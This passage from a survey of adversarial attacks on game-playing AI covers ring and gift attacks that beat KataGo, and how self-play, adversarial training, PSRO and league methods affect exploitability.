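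Midway through its training, the adversary used a method related to the ring strategy to beat KataGo when KataGo played without search. It drew KataGo into forming a large group with few liberties, surrounded by many small threats, and then captured the whole group. Most of these groups were not rings. The method almost never worked when KataGo searched 4,096 positions, and the adversary gradually replaced it with the ring strategy. This suggests that KataGo's network had more than one weakness of this kind, and that search compensated better for the others.

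### How much extra search helps

More search helps KataGo, since the adversary's win rate falls as KataGo's visits increase. To test whether more search improves its judgment of decisive positions, Wang and colleagues took ten games that KataGo had lost at 1,600 visits to an earlier version of the adversary. The expert identified KataGo's last chance to win in each game, and KataGo then searched that position with more visits. At 500,000 visits, it preferred a winning move in eight of the ten positions.

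The adversary adapted when it trained against deeper search. When KataGo lost at 1,600 visits, its last chance came an average of 6.4 moves before the adversary captured the ring. When it lost at ten million visits, the average was 8.4 moves. KataGo has to search further ahead to detect the threat, and the number of possible continuations grows quickly with each extra move.

Wang and colleagues also took five positions from games that KataGo had lost at a million visits and had it search each one with a billion visits. It still chose a losing move in all five. They estimate that a billion visits is about a hundred times what programs use in typical tournaments against each other.

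The adversary could also play better. It lost nine of the 50 games at a million visits, and in five of those it had reached a winning position before letting the ring escape. When it simulated some of KataGo's search, it found a winning move in all five positions, sometimes with only ten simulated visits. The win rates in the table therefore probably understate what a better-equipped attacker could achieve. Increasing the adversary's own search beyond 600 visits did not help.

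### Amateurs, other programs and a human expert

A novice on the team played both adversaries to check that they had not simply become strong players. The novice beat the passing adversary by 253.5 and 314.5 points and the cyclic adversary by 36.5 and 65.5, according to *Human games*, a web page by the same team. The team also ran the cyclic adversary for a month on KGS, an online Go server, where it played over 2,300 games against the public and settled at around 17 kyu, a novice rank.

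These games slightly understate the adversary's strength, because its search predicted the humans' replies as if KataGo were playing. Wang and colleagues doubt that a better model of the humans would have changed much, because the adversary did poorly even against other versions of KataGo it had not trained on.

The adversary also did poorly against other programs, winning 8 of 132 games (6.1%) against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 (3.5%) against ELF OpenGo, both at strengths that Wang and colleagues consider superhuman. A novice-level player should win none of these games, so the other programs do have the weakness, but the win rates are too low to much concern anyone relying on them. As in its games against humans, the adversary was predicting KataGo's replies, so its opponents kept making moves it had not predicted.

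A person was much better at adapting the attack. Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert on the team, studied the adversary's games and then played without computer help. Pelrine first set up a small inside group for the program to surround, then surrounded the resulting ring, and finally secured the capture before the program defended. Throughout, Pelrine had to hold enough of the rest of the board for the capture to decide the game.

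On KGS, Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, a bot based on KataGo and the strongest one available there at the time. In the fifteenth game, Pelrine captured the ring but lost on points. Pelrine also beat KataGo and Leela Zero when they searched 100,000 positions per move, and won six of nine games against Leela Zero at 4,096 visits.

Pelrine then gave JBXKata005 three, five and nine extra stones at the start, and won each time. A top human player who received nine stones would almost never lose to any human or machine. At move 141 of the nine-stone game, Pelrine's encirclement had so many gaps that the bot could easily have saved its group, but it never did, and it resigned at move 227.

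Other people have used ring attacks against ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, FineArt and Sai. This is probably the most important result for judging how serious the weakness is, because it means people can use the strategy even on programs whose networks only the developer has seen.

### What "superhuman" means for a program like this

KataGo is clearly stronger than people who play ordinary Go. In Seoul Shinmun's interview *AI·인간의 미래, ‘공존’에 달렸다… 맞설 수 없다면 ‘동행’이 답이다* (2026), given after his handicap match in July 2026, Shin Jin-seo said that beating AI without a handicap would be impossible even if all of humanity made it a goal. He had never beaten KataGo in practice games with two extra stones, although the practice versions were weaker than the one in the match. Few professionals could hold out in practice games even with three, according to Kyunghyang Shinmun's *신공지능*. 羅 (2026) reported in *擊敗圍棋AI改寫歷史！韓棋手申真諝「3戰逆轉勝」*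 that the match version ran on just four consumer graphics cards and had 20 seconds per move.

Shin said he had planned to play defensively and take advantage of KataGo only ever playing the move it rates best. This plan worked in the third game, but it was a way of protecting a lead he had been given.

The best player in the world won narrowly with a two-stone handicap from KataGo, while Pelrine won after giving a nine-stone handicap to a program built on it. The comparison isn't exact because the programs were different versions on different hardware, but no plausible difference between them could account for an eleven-stone gap.

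Rating systems have the same problem. Elo, for example, assumes that strength is transitive. It gives each player one number and predicts results from the difference between two players' numbers. Wang and colleagues estimated that KataGo with 512 visits would have a rating of about 4,500, compared with 3,845 for the top human, which implies that KataGo would win about 98% of their games. Elo also predicts that a 17-kyu player would almost never beat KataGo, but the cyclic adversary won 97% of its games when KataGo used eight times as much search. The estimate of KataGo's rating also relies on strength being transitive.

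KataGo's results are superhuman against opponents who try to win by playing good Go, but KataGo does not choose better moves than a human in every position. At move 189 in the game above, an ordinary club player would have chosen a better move.

### Ke Jie's remarks and KataGo's newer networks

The professional Ke Jie lost 0–3 to AlphaGo in 2017. Yangcheng Evening News' *第三次围棋“人机大战”开打* (2026) describes the loss as the moment when the gap between humans and machines came to seem unbridgeable. In August 2026, Ke said in a livestream that the strongest Go programs can now be beaten by "playing dumb". *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), a user's post on the Chinese news portal ifeng, summarises his remarks. Ke said that people had used a very weak AI to beat top programs, and that humans had then found they could do the same by playing messy moves that the program follows passively until it is worn down.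 He said they can win this way even after giving the program a nine-stone handicap. Ke called this exploiting a bug rather than winning by real strength.

Ke added that he would certainly have beaten AlphaGo if he had known about the bug in 2017. That is possible, since the attack works on several programs with similar designs, but nobody can check because DeepMind never released AlphaGo.

The remarks closely match the work of Wang and colleagues, including the nine stones, and seem to describe the same discovery. The post includes no game records and doesn't specify the program or version Ke had in mind. It is therefore evidence that the attack has become well known among top players, but not that it still works on the programs of 2026.

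The win rates in the table are for KataGo as it was in 2022. Its developers began adding ring positions to its training in December 2022, and the newest network that Wang and colleagues tested dates from May 2023. Nobody seems to have published an attack on KataGo's networks from 2025 or 2026.

### Searching for losing positions directly

All these attacks require an opponent who can steer the game to a position where the victim fails. Researchers can also search for such positions directly, without needing an opponent to reach them. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (Samvelyan, 2024) describes one such method, MADRID, and applies it to TiZero, an agent that controls a team in a football video game.

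MADRID divides the pitch into 160 cells and sorts situations by which cell the ball is in. For each cell and each of several *reference policies*, which are other agents that can play the same game, it stores the worst situation for TiZero found so far. It repeatedly picks a stored situation and alters it slightly, for example by moving the ball or some of the players. It then lets TiZero and a reference policy play on from there and estimates TiZero's *regret*, which is how much worse TiZero does than the reference policy. If the regret is higher than that of the situation stored for the new ball position, the new situation replaces the stored one.

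Using regret keeps the search from filling up with hopeless situations. If the other team is about to score and no one could stop it, the reference policy does as badly as TiZero and the regret is close to zero. High regret means that some existing agent would have done better, so TiZero made an avoidable mistake. However, the method would miss any weakness that TiZero shares with all the reference policies.

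MADRID maps TiZero's weaknesses across the whole pitch. It is designed to collect many different weaknesses, whereas an adversary like the one that beat KataGo usually settles on one winning strategy, so developers learn about only one. In one of Samvelyan's examples, TiZero makes a mistake involving the offside rule.

Wang and colleagues constructed a similar example for Go by hand. On their board, Black has several separate columns of stones and can always win by following a simple rule. If White plays between two of the columns, Black connects those two, and otherwise Black connects any other two. When KataGo played both sides from this position, Black lost 40% of the time.

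An opponent may have no way to create such situations in a real game, as with the Go positions that researchers altered by adding meaningless stones. The ring attack is more worrying because the adversary started from an empty board, and KataGo's own moves led to the losing position.

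## Why training by self-play leaves weaknesses

KataGo trained on millions of games against an opponent that exploited its mistakes, yet its own moves still lead it into the ring attack. A theorem from 1951 shows that one form of self-play converges to an unexploitable policy, but practical training differs from that procedure in ways that can allow weaknesses like KataGo's.

### What fictitious play guarantees

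The theorem is about *fictitious play*, which George Brown devised in 1949 as a way to compute equilibria. Two players play the same game repeatedly, and in each round each player assumes that the other will pick at random from its own past moves, and plays a best response. Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that in two-player zero-sum games the frequencies of the players' moves converge to a Nash equilibrium. The guarantee does not extend to other games. *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018) describes a non-zero-sum variation on rock-paper-scissors, found by Lloyd Shapley in 1964, in which fictitious play never reaches an equilibrium.

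Robinson's theorem applies to how often each player has chosen each move over all past rounds. In rock-paper-scissors, both players go through increasingly long runs of paper, then scissors, then rock. The frequencies approach one third each, so the exploitability of a strategy that mixes moves in those proportions falls towards zero. But the theorem doesn't cover the move chosen in any single round, which is predictable and always loses to its best response.

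Fictitious play can also converge extremely slowly. In 1959 Samuel Karlin conjectured that NashConv, the two players' combined exploitability, shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt{t}$ after $t$ rounds. A 2014 counterexample depended on breaking ties between equally good moves in an unfavorable way. *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play* (2025) gave a counterexample that has no ties after the first move, a game with ten actions per player in which NashConv shrinks only as $t^{-1/3}$. Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono (2026), in *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play*, then proved that the exponent can be arbitrarily close to zero. For every whole number $k \ge 2$ they construct a game with $(k+1)^2 - 5$ actions in which NashConv shrinks as $t^{-1/k}$, so cutting it to a tenth eventually takes about $10^k$ times as many rounds. The result has been checked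 in Lean, a proof-checking language.

| Actions per player | NashConv after $t$ rounds | Extra rounds needed to cut it to a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | $t^{-1/2}$ | 100 times as many |
| 11 | $t^{-1/3}$ | 1,000 times as many |
| 20 | $t^{-1/4}$ | 10,000 times as many |
| 76 | $t^{-1/8}$ | 100 million times as many |

These games are designed to make fictitious play converge slowly, but it reaches Karlin's rate in some simple families of games, including generalised rock-paper-scissors. Nobody knows how fictitious play would behave in Go, so the result does not explain KataGo's weakness. It does mean that we can infer little about a training run of any practical length from a proof of eventual convergence.

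### What practical self-play leaves out

To play the average that fictitious play produces, a program would have to pick one of its past versions at random before each game and use it for the whole game. Developers normally release the latest network instead. This can be disastrous in poker, because the latest version may be as predictable as a rock-paper-scissors player in the middle of a long run of paper. It probably matters less in Go, which has no hidden information and therefore has an optimal policy that doesn't randomize.

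Fictitious play also needs an exact best response in every round. Czempin and Gleave (2022), in *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*, point out that reinforcement learning may never find one, because it can get stuck at a policy that no small change improves, or the network may be unable to represent the best response. AlphaZero-style training moves the network towards the choices of its own search, which uses that same network to select what to examine, rather than towards a best response.

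Exact best responses make fictitious play explore, so training without them can leave mistakes uncorrected. In the Left/Right game, suppose the victim would answer Right with the bad move b. An opponent who calculates an exact best response switches to Right immediately, and the victim then learns to answer with a. But an opponent who learns by trial and error and has settled on Left may rarely try Right again, so the victim keeps b as its answer to Right.

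Two policies trained against each other can look like an equilibrium because neither player gains by changing its play a little, even though one could gain a lot by playing very differently. Gleave and colleagues call this a local equilibrium and expected their attack to work even against victims that had reached one. Their adversary starts from a random network, which probably plays very differently from the style that the victim and its training partner share.

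### Cycles and the spinning top

Self-play can also cycle through strategies without improving overall. *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (2019) explains that self-play relies on the assumption that a version that beats the previous one also beats all earlier versions. In rock-paper-scissors, a learner that always trains against its latest version moves from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock, even though each new version beats the one before it.

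Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues argued in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (2020) that this problem fades with skill in the games people like to play. They arrange all possible strategies by strength in a shape whose width at each height shows how much non-transitivity there is. The shape is narrow at the bottom, because few strategies lose to everything, wide in the middle, where different styles beat each other in cycles, and narrow again at the top, where skill matters more than style. If they are right, a program as strong as KataGo should be above most of the cycles.

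Czarnecki and colleagues proved that very long cycles exist, including one in Go with at least $2^{1000}$ strategies. In their construction, each player encodes an identifying number in its early stones, all placed in its own half of the board. Once the players have identified each other, they use a table to look up which of them is supposed to win, and play accordingly. The table can contain any pattern of wins and losses, including a cycle through every strategy. These strategies are weak, and no one trying to win would use them.

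The narrow top is a hypothesis, which "Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" tested by sampling. For most games, the sample was about 1,000 agents, made from standard search programs with different search depths and random seeds, plus some that tried to lose. The paper treated the choice of agent as a game in itself, and the agents used in that game's equilibrium formed the top cluster. Those agents were removed and the process was repeated until none were left. The size of each cluster served as a measure of non-transitivity. The clusters were largest at middling strength in all the real games examined. But the Go board was only 3×3, and even noughts and crosses has more than $10^{567}$ distinct deterministic strategies, so the sample leaves out almost all possible strategies.

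Records of human games fit the same shape. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) found the most non-transitivity between ratings of 1300 and 1700, well below master level, and *JiangJun* (2023) found a similar shape in Xiangqi (Chinese chess).

Wang and colleagues cite their Go results as evidence against relying on this picture. Amateurs beat their adversary, which beats a program that beats professionals, so the cycle includes a player near the very top.

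Adding such an adversary to a sample can change which players the clustering method puts in the top cluster. In a sample of KataGo, an amateur and the cyclic adversary, the results form a near-perfect game of rock-paper-scissors, so the equilibrium uses each player about a third of the time and all three belong to the top cluster. Without the adversary, KataGo would be there alone. Czarnecki and colleagues could not have found a cycle like this by sampling search programs, because none of those programs had been trained to beat one particular opponent.

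The spinning-top hypothesis could still be right, because it holds only that cycles become rare close to perfect play, and KataGo, though far better than humans, may be a long way from that. But in that case the hypothesis gives no reason to think any existing Go program is safe from exploitation. A few cycles among the strongest players would also be compatible with the hypothesis, but an attacker needs only one to exploit a program.

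The best reply is in the original paper, where Czarnecki and colleagues warned that a learning algorithm trained to beat certain opponents may find a very weak, highly exploitable strategy that happens to beat them. They mention the exploits that humans found in OpenAI Five, and argue that non-transitivity may affect algorithms much more than it affects people. Read this way, the spinning top describes players who are trying to play well against everyone, so it was never a good reason to expect that a program trained against one fixed victim would fail.

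### Unfamiliar positions are not enough

The experiments with humanoids suggest that KataGo's blind spot is at most partly due to the adversary creating positions unlike those in training, where neural networks are unreliable. The random and motionless opponents were also unfamiliar to the victims, but they almost never won in sumo or You Shall Not Pass.

Gleave and colleagues also recorded the victims' *activations*, the numbers that a network's units produce while it plays, and fitted a statistical model to those that arose against an ordinary opponent. The adversary caused the least typical activations, but those caused by the random opponent were only slightly more typical. In humanoid sumo, even some ordinary opponents caused activations about as unusual as the random opponent did. The victims could therefore cope with very unfamiliar play, as long as it had not been chosen to make them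 lose.

The same two opponents did much better in the penalty shoot-out, so unfamiliar behavior does some harm by itself. But in most of these games, beating the victim required searching for the right kind of unfamiliar behavior.

### A Go program with a different kind of network

KataGo, Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo all use *convolutional* networks, in which each layer mainly combines information from neighbouring points on the board. Wu suggested that such a network learns to judge a group by passing counts of its liberties from stone to stone. This works unless the group forms a ring, where the count can travel around the ring and include the same liberties again, making the group look safer than it is. Wu was more than 70% confident that something like this was happening.

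To test whether the type of network caused the weakness, Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program that used a *vision transformer*. In a transformer, every part of the board can exchange information with every other part in a single layer, so the network has less need to pass counts along a chain of stones. The program trained only on its own games, so it could not have picked up the weakness by imitating a convolutional program.

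Training took 563 GPU-days on V100s. The program was weaker than KataGo with the same amount of compute, but at 32,768 visits per move it won two of three games against professionals. The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, describes it as just short of superhuman at that setting.

The ring attack still worked against the new transformer program. After further training against it, the adversary won 78% of games when the program used 65,536 visits. The original adversary, which had never played against a transformer, won 2.5% of games at 512 visits, a low rate, though a novice should win none. A human expert could also carry out the attack, and the program misjudged rings even on an 11×11 board.

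This rules out convolution as a necessary cause, but the type of network may still matter. Tseng and colleagues leave open whether a much deeper transformer would do better. They also cite a program that combines convolution with a transformer and handled a set of ring positions better than a convolutional network of similar size, though it still made mistakes. Wu's account may also hold in a modified form, since a transformer could learn the same faulty way of counting if that method is easy to learn and nearly always works.

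### What KataGo gets wrong about a ring

KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning stays near 100% until shortly before its ring is captured, which shows that the fault lies in how it evaluates positions. Wang and colleagues compared its predictions with the actual results and found that, in games the adversary won, its error was unusually high for most of the game and fell to about the level of its self-play games only 40 to 50 moves from the end. In some games the estimate swung wildly before settling. In one randomly chosen game, it changed sharply several times between moves 248 and 272, during a fight over repeated captures. The adversary's own estimates changed much more slowly and were less confident.

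This overconfidence also weakens the search. If almost every move appears to win 99% of the time, the estimated values of a saving move and a losing one barely differ, so the policy network's move probabilities determine where the search goes.

To find where in the network the error arises, Wang and colleagues compared KataGo's activations at each layer for a position containing a ring and a position that differed by a single stone, which broke the ring. A layer consists of many *channels*, each a grid with one number for every point on the board. The activations were fairly similar up to layer 25 but differed strongly at layer 26, mostly in a few channels.

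The same channels stood out when Wang and colleagues gave a ring position to two networks, the original KataGo and a later version that its developers had trained on rings. The training had changed the activations in much the same way as breaking the ring did. This suggests that the problem involves a fairly specific part of KataGo's calculation rather than a general weakness on unusual boards. The evidence is only correlational, though, because Wang and colleagues did not alter those channels to see whether KataGo's evaluation improved.

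### Is a single opponent to blame?

With the convolutional network ruled out, Tseng and colleagues regard self-play as a likely remaining cause. A program that only plays opponents of its own strength and style may explore too little and settle on a method of judging groups that fails badly on rings. This argument is by elimination, and they acknowledge that the shared cause could also be deep learning in general. Rings are also rare in games between good human players, so a network trained on human games might well learn the same faulty method.

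If the single opponent is the problem, training against many opponents should help. Czempin and Gleave tried this in two small games. In Laser Tag, two agents on a grid score points by hitting each other with a beam. Some agents trained by ordinary self-play were easy to beat and others were very robust, although only the random starting point of their training differed. We would expect this variation if self-play settles into different local equilibria.

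Training the victim against up to 80 opponents made the results more consistent and delayed the first successful attack. With 80 opponents, an adversary needed almost twice as many steps to beat the victim as it did after self-play. But training the opponents made each step of the victim's training take about 80 times as much computation, and adversaries that kept training eventually did better against these victims than against victims trained by self-play.

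In the other game, Simple Push, one agent has to work out from the other's movements which of two landmarks is the real target. Training this agent against two opponents made it clearly more robust than self-play did, but using 16 did not improve it further. Training against a single opponent therefore seems to be part of the problem, but adding more opponents does not reliably solve it. Czempin and Gleave's opponents differed only in their random starting points, so they may not have provided much variety.

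### Exact measurements in five games

None of this shows that self-play is worse than the alternatives. *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2025) compared it with methods designed to reach equilibrium, using five games small enough to calculate exploitability exactly. One was a version of Liar's Dice. The others were versions of noughts and crosses and the connection game Hex, played on nine-cell boards, in which players cannot see each other's moves. Each game has between 6 million and 27 million situations that a player can tell apart, compared with 936 in Leduc poker.

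They tested three general-purpose *policy-gradient* methods, which adjust a network to make well-rewarded actions more likely, in plain self-play. The specialised methods included one based on fictitious play, one based on counterfactual regret minimisation, and PSRO, which builds a collection of policies by repeatedly adding a best response to an equilibrium mixture of the earlier ones. They tried 50 different settings of each method per game, then did ten new runs with each of the best five, for a total of 7,000 runs of 10 million steps each.

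None of the specialised methods did better than the general-purpose ones, and most did clearly worse. Exploitability here is the score a policy's worst-case opponent gets against it, averaged over the two seats, with +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. A policy with exploitability 1 therefore loses every game to that opponent.

| Method | Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe | Abrupt Dark Hex |
|---|---|---|
| Magnetic mirror descent, one of the general-purpose methods | about 0.14 | about 0.20 |
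| PSRO, median of 50 settings | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| PSRO, cut-off for the best tenth of settings | 0.79 | 0.75 |

If there are no draws, an exploitability of 0.20 means the best response wins 60% of games. The figures for magnetic mirror descent come from a trained attacker, not an exact calculation, so the true values may be higher. They also come from a working configuration, while the PSRO figures cover a range of settings that includes poor ones. The table therefore exaggerates the difference, but the exact results across all the runs show a difference in the same direction.

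The successful methods were not naive self-play, which in games like these can go in circles and end up as exploitable as possible. Magnetic mirror descent chooses its next policy by

$$\pi_{t+1} = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{A \sim \pi}\, q(A) \;-\; \alpha\, \text{KL}(\pi, \rho) \;-\; \frac{1}{\eta}\, \text{KL}(\pi, \pi_t)$$

where $q(A)$ is the value of action $A$ and KL measures how much two policies differ. The first term favours actions that score well. The second keeps the policy close to a reference policy $\rho$, for instance one that chooses at random, and the third prevents large jumps from the current policy $\pi_t$. The other two general-purpose methods have similar parts. Rudolph and colleagues found that the reward for randomness made a large difference. The best average results came with a weight between 0.05 and 0.2, while popular software libraries set it between 0 and 0.01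 by default. Some of self-play's poor reputation may therefore come from badly chosen settings.

Rudolph and colleagues are careful about how far this goes. Four of their five games are much alike, they tested one version of each specialised approach where dozens exist, and longer training might change the order. The self-play policies were also still far from equilibrium. A form of counterfactual regret minimisation that stores every situation separately, with no neural network, got below 0.002 in both games in the table. (Its figures may be on a scale twice as large, which makes no difference to the comparison.)

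Rewarding randomness would probably help less with KataGo's blind spot than in a game with nine cells, where a player who sometimes moves at random soon reaches most kinds of position. On a full Go board, random moves would almost never build a large ring and surround it, which takes the adversary more than a hundred well-chosen moves.

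## Whether training against attackers removes the weaknesses

If a program loses because its training rarely reached certain positions, *adversarial training* can add them by exposing the program to attacks until it learns to resist them. In Go, this has reliably stopped the attacks used in training, but researchers have then found new ones, usually with a small fraction of the compute used to train the program.

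### Adding ring positions to KataGo's training

KataGo's developers began repairing the ring weakness in December 2022. They started 0.08% of self-play games from hand-written positions based on the ring attack, and KataGo played both sides from there. Online players kept finding other ring positions, and the developers added them, raising the share to a few tenths of a percent. The repair had little effect for several hundred million training steps, but the original adversary eventually stopped winning.

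That adversary was still playing the strategy it had learned against the old network. When Tseng and colleagues trained it further against a repaired one, its win rate rose from 0% to 92%, using 8% as much compute as the defence had. The winning strategy was a slight variant of the old one. The 92% presumably applies when KataGo searches fairly little, since none of the retrained adversaries won more than 75% of games against KataGo's repaired networks at 4,096 visits.

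A retrained ring adversary won 65% of games against KataGo's December 2023 network at 4,096 visits and 27% at 65,536. KataGo's developer added positions from the adversary's games to the training data in February 2024, and by May the adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits had dropped to 3%. Tseng and colleagues then trained another adversary, which captures larger, oblong rings. It won 75% of games against the May 2024 network at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536, and it was still improving when they stopped training it.

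The repairs helped, and KataGo now needs far less search to withstand attack. The original adversary won 72% of its games against the 2022 network even at ten million visits. Fewer kinds of ring may also work now. The adversary trained against the December 2023 network built almost the same shape inside the ring in every game, whereas the original adversary varied it. Tseng and colleagues did not attack the larger networks that KataGo began releasing in May 2024.

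### The gift attack

Tseng and colleagues also looked for weaknesses that had nothing to do with rings. They went back to an early version of the original adversary, saved before it had learned the ring strategy, and trained it against the December 2023 network. It found what they call the *gift attack*:

1. KataGo adds a stone next to one of its own, for no good reason, and the adversary captures both by placing a single stone.
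2. KataGo needs to capture that stone back. But this would recreate the board as it stood before KataGo added its stone, so the superko rule forbids it.
3. The adversary has arranged the surrounding stones so that the delay brings one of its dead groups back to life, which costs KataGo the game.

KataGo's mistake of giving away stones is strange because its network receives a list of the moves that superko forbids, and the gift would gain nothing even without that rule. A human would not offer the stones. The adversary won 91% of games against KataGo at 512 visits per move, well above the 64 that this network needs for superhuman play. Training the adversary took about 6% as much compute as training KataGo. It won far less often when KataGo searched more deeply. After KataGo's developer also added positions from this attack to the training data, the adversary lost all 200 test games against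 the May 2024 network.

KataGo's developer checked older networks and found that they misjudged the same positions. The gift weakness had therefore existed for some time, and training on rings had neither caused nor removed it.

Tseng and colleagues had to intervene in the adversary's training to find the attack. At one stage, the adversary prolonged 59% of its training games to the 900-move limit, where the program scored the unfinished board. They worried that it was learning to stall in positions that looked won but weren't, so they stopped this by making a game that hit the limit count as worse than an ordinary defeat.

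### Nine rounds of attack and defence

A developer could also train attackers and defend against them in advance, repeating this until no attacks are left. Tseng and colleagues tried this with the 2022 KataGo network, using a larger share of adversarial games than KataGo's developers had. In each round, the victim played 18% of its training games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself, to preserve its general strength. The researchers then froze the victim and trained the adversary until it won again or used up its training budget.

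| Round | Training the victim (GPU-days) | Training the adversary (GPU-days) | Most visits the victim used while the adversary trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61 | 238 | 1,024 |
| 2 | 16 | 439 | 1,024 |
| 3 | 10 | 273 | 256 |
| 4 | 8 | 1,195 | 256 |
| 5 | 12 | 862 | 32 |
| 6 | 38 | 304 | 16 |
| 7 | 20 | 491 | 64 |
| 8 | 32 | 308 | 16 |
| 9 | 85 | 1,005 | 512 |

Defending against known attacks took far less compute than training them. The nine defences took 282 GPU-days in total, while the attacks took 5,114, or 18 times as much. Tseng and colleagues think a better curriculum would have saved about 420 GPU-days of attack training in round 4. With 256 visits, each victim soon won more than 95% of games against the adversary it had trained on, though it rarely reached 100% even against such weak play.

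The victims from the middle rounds still had weaknesses, even though the adversaries in those rounds could no longer beat victims that searched deeply. The ninth adversary beat all nine victims at 4,096 visits, including those from rounds 5, 6 and 8, so the earlier adversaries had probably got stuck on poor strategies. Against the final victim, the ninth adversary won 59% of games at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. Counting all the adversaries it descended from, its training took 26% as much compute as the final victim's.

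Tseng and colleagues also attacked the final victim with two adversaries that had no access to the intermediate victims:

- One started from the early version of the original adversary. It won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. It leaves many of its own stones open to immediate capture, and the victim protects a connection instead of capturing them, which loses the whole ring.
- The other started from the finished ring adversary. It won 91% at 512 visits and 5% at 4,096. It opens by passing several times, which works partly because a KataGo setting discourages the victim from passing in reply and winning at once.

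The adversary that won 81% of its games used slightly less than 5% as much compute as the victim. That figure counts the compute for the first eight rounds of attacks as part of the victim's training, which is fair because the defence depended on them. Without them, the figure is about 6%.

The new adversary passed a 60% win rate at 256 visits after about 500 GPU-days, sooner than the original adversary had learned to beat the undefended network. The defence worked better with more search, and the new adversary stopped improving there before it became a threat. But a plateau is weak evidence that an attack has failed for good, because the original ring adversary made little progress for hundreds of GPU-days before it suddenly found a strategy that worked against deep search.

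The defence made the network weaker in ordinary games. With both sides at 4,096 visits, the undefended 2022 network won 66% of games against the final victim that had started as a copy of it.

### Remembering old attacks without learning the general lesson

If the victim forgets old attacks, repeated retraining can cycle through the same strategies, as self-play does in rock-paper-scissors. *PATROL* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2023) shows this with matching pennies, a game in which two players each choose heads or tails. The victim wins if the coins match, and the adversary wins if they differ. The victim keeps switching between always playing heads and always playing tails. After each retraining, it beats the attack it has just seen but loses every game to the next one.

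This didn't happen in Go. Each victim still trained on games from all previous rounds, and with modest search it could usually beat every earlier adversary. But a slightly different ring was a new problem for it. One adversary built a very large group inside the ring, others built a small one, and others used repeated captures there. A person who knows how to stop one of these attacks can stop them all, by capturing the inside group before the ring is captured. The victims seem to have learned each version more or less separately.

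The gift attack and the variety of rings suggest that KataGo had more than one or two faults, but the poor results of the new attacks at high search suggest that repairs make some difference. Tseng and colleagues think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might still protect a Go program completely. Defending takes little compute, so they need a faster way to find varied attacks. Switching to a vision transformer didn't remove the weakness either.

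### Leagues, response oracles and populations

Instead of waiting for attacks, a developer can train a program against many opponents from the start. *Policy-space response oracles*, or PSRO, builds up the opponents one at a time. In rock-paper-scissors it would go like this:

1. Start with a single policy, always rock. The best response is always paper, so add it.
2. Find the equilibrium of the game in which players may use only the policies collected so far. With rock and paper, that is always paper. The best response is always scissors, so add it.
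3. With all three, the equilibrium is to play each a third of the time. No best response gains anything, so stop.

PSRO avoids the cycle that simple retraining gets stuck in because it keeps the old policies and computes how to mix them. But each step needs a best response, and in Go the relevant best response is something like the ring adversary, which took more than 2,000 GPU-days to train. If each step adds an ordinary strong opponent instead, the collection of policies can grow for a long time without including one that exposes the weakness.

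DeepMind's AlphaStar, which plays the strategy video game StarCraft II, first learned a range of human strategies from records of human games. According to *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, it then trained in a *league*, towards a best response against a mixture of opponents. One opponent, the main exploiter, trained only to beat the main agent, which was the one DeepMind meant to use. Two league exploiters looked for weaknesses in the league as a whole. AlphaStar reached the top rank on the public server, but its main agent later proved fragile against some uncommon strategies. *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* describes exploiters that train towards specified goals, which makes them much better at finding weaknesses. The resulting agent was superhuman and needed orders of magnitude less compute than AlphaStar.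 Better exploiters could also help with the shortage of attacks in Go, though nobody seems to have tried this method there.

*Population training*, which Czempin and Gleave tested in Laser Tag and Simple Push, is simpler, but it reduces the amount of training an attacker needs relative to the defender. In Laser Tag, an adversary needed up to 60% as many steps as it took to train a self-play victim. Against a victim trained with 80 opponents, the adversary needed more steps than before, but only about 1.5% as many as the victim and its opponents together.

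In Simple Push, an adversary that trained for as long as a population-trained victim did no better than an ordinary opponent. However, Czempin and Gleave's attack had failed in the standard version of the game, so they made the game easier to attack by letting the players send each other meaningless messages. With a vocabulary of 50 or more messages, an adversary could learn to confuse a self-play victim, even though the victim would have lost nothing by ignoring them. A little variety in training may have been enough to teach victims to ignore the messages, in which case the result is weak evidence about harder games.

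### Exploiters in Street Fighter

*FightLadder* (2024), a set of fighting games for testing learning programs, directly compares these methods. It covers five ways of training a pair of agents to play the same character in Street Fighter II, one on each side of the screen. All the agents had some experience against the game's hardest built-in opponent. After training, the researchers froze each method's highest-rated agents and trained an exploiter against each one until the exploiter stopped improving.

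| Training method | Elo rating (left, right) | Exploiter's win rate (against left, right) |
|---|---|---|
| Built-in opponent only | not given | 99%, 99% |
| Two agents learning against each other | 1082, 1164 | 96%, 91% |
| The same, learning at different speeds | 1080, 919 | 96%, 90% |
| Fictitious self-play | 1079, 1150 | 100%, 95% |
| PSRO | 1262, 1517 | 97%, 88% |
| League | 1682, 1503 | 94%, 94% |

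On the left side, the league agent is rated 600 points above the agent trained against a single partner, which corresponds to winning about 97% of games. Yet exploiters beat the two agents almost equally often, with a difference within the margin of error. The league had also trained for about 14 times as many steps. People could also beat the agents fairly consistently with simple tactics, such as crouching defensively and kicking low at the right moment.

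Ding's (2026) doctoral thesis, *Reinforcement Learning*, reprints these results unchanged, so the figures date from 2024. The agents are also of modest strength, and most are rated below the game's built-in opponent, which is rated 1395 on the left and 1541 on the right. A league trained on AlphaStar's scale might be much harder to exploit. Still, the comparison shows that training against varied opponents can make an agent far stronger without making it noticeably harder to exploit.

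### PATROL and its convergence proof

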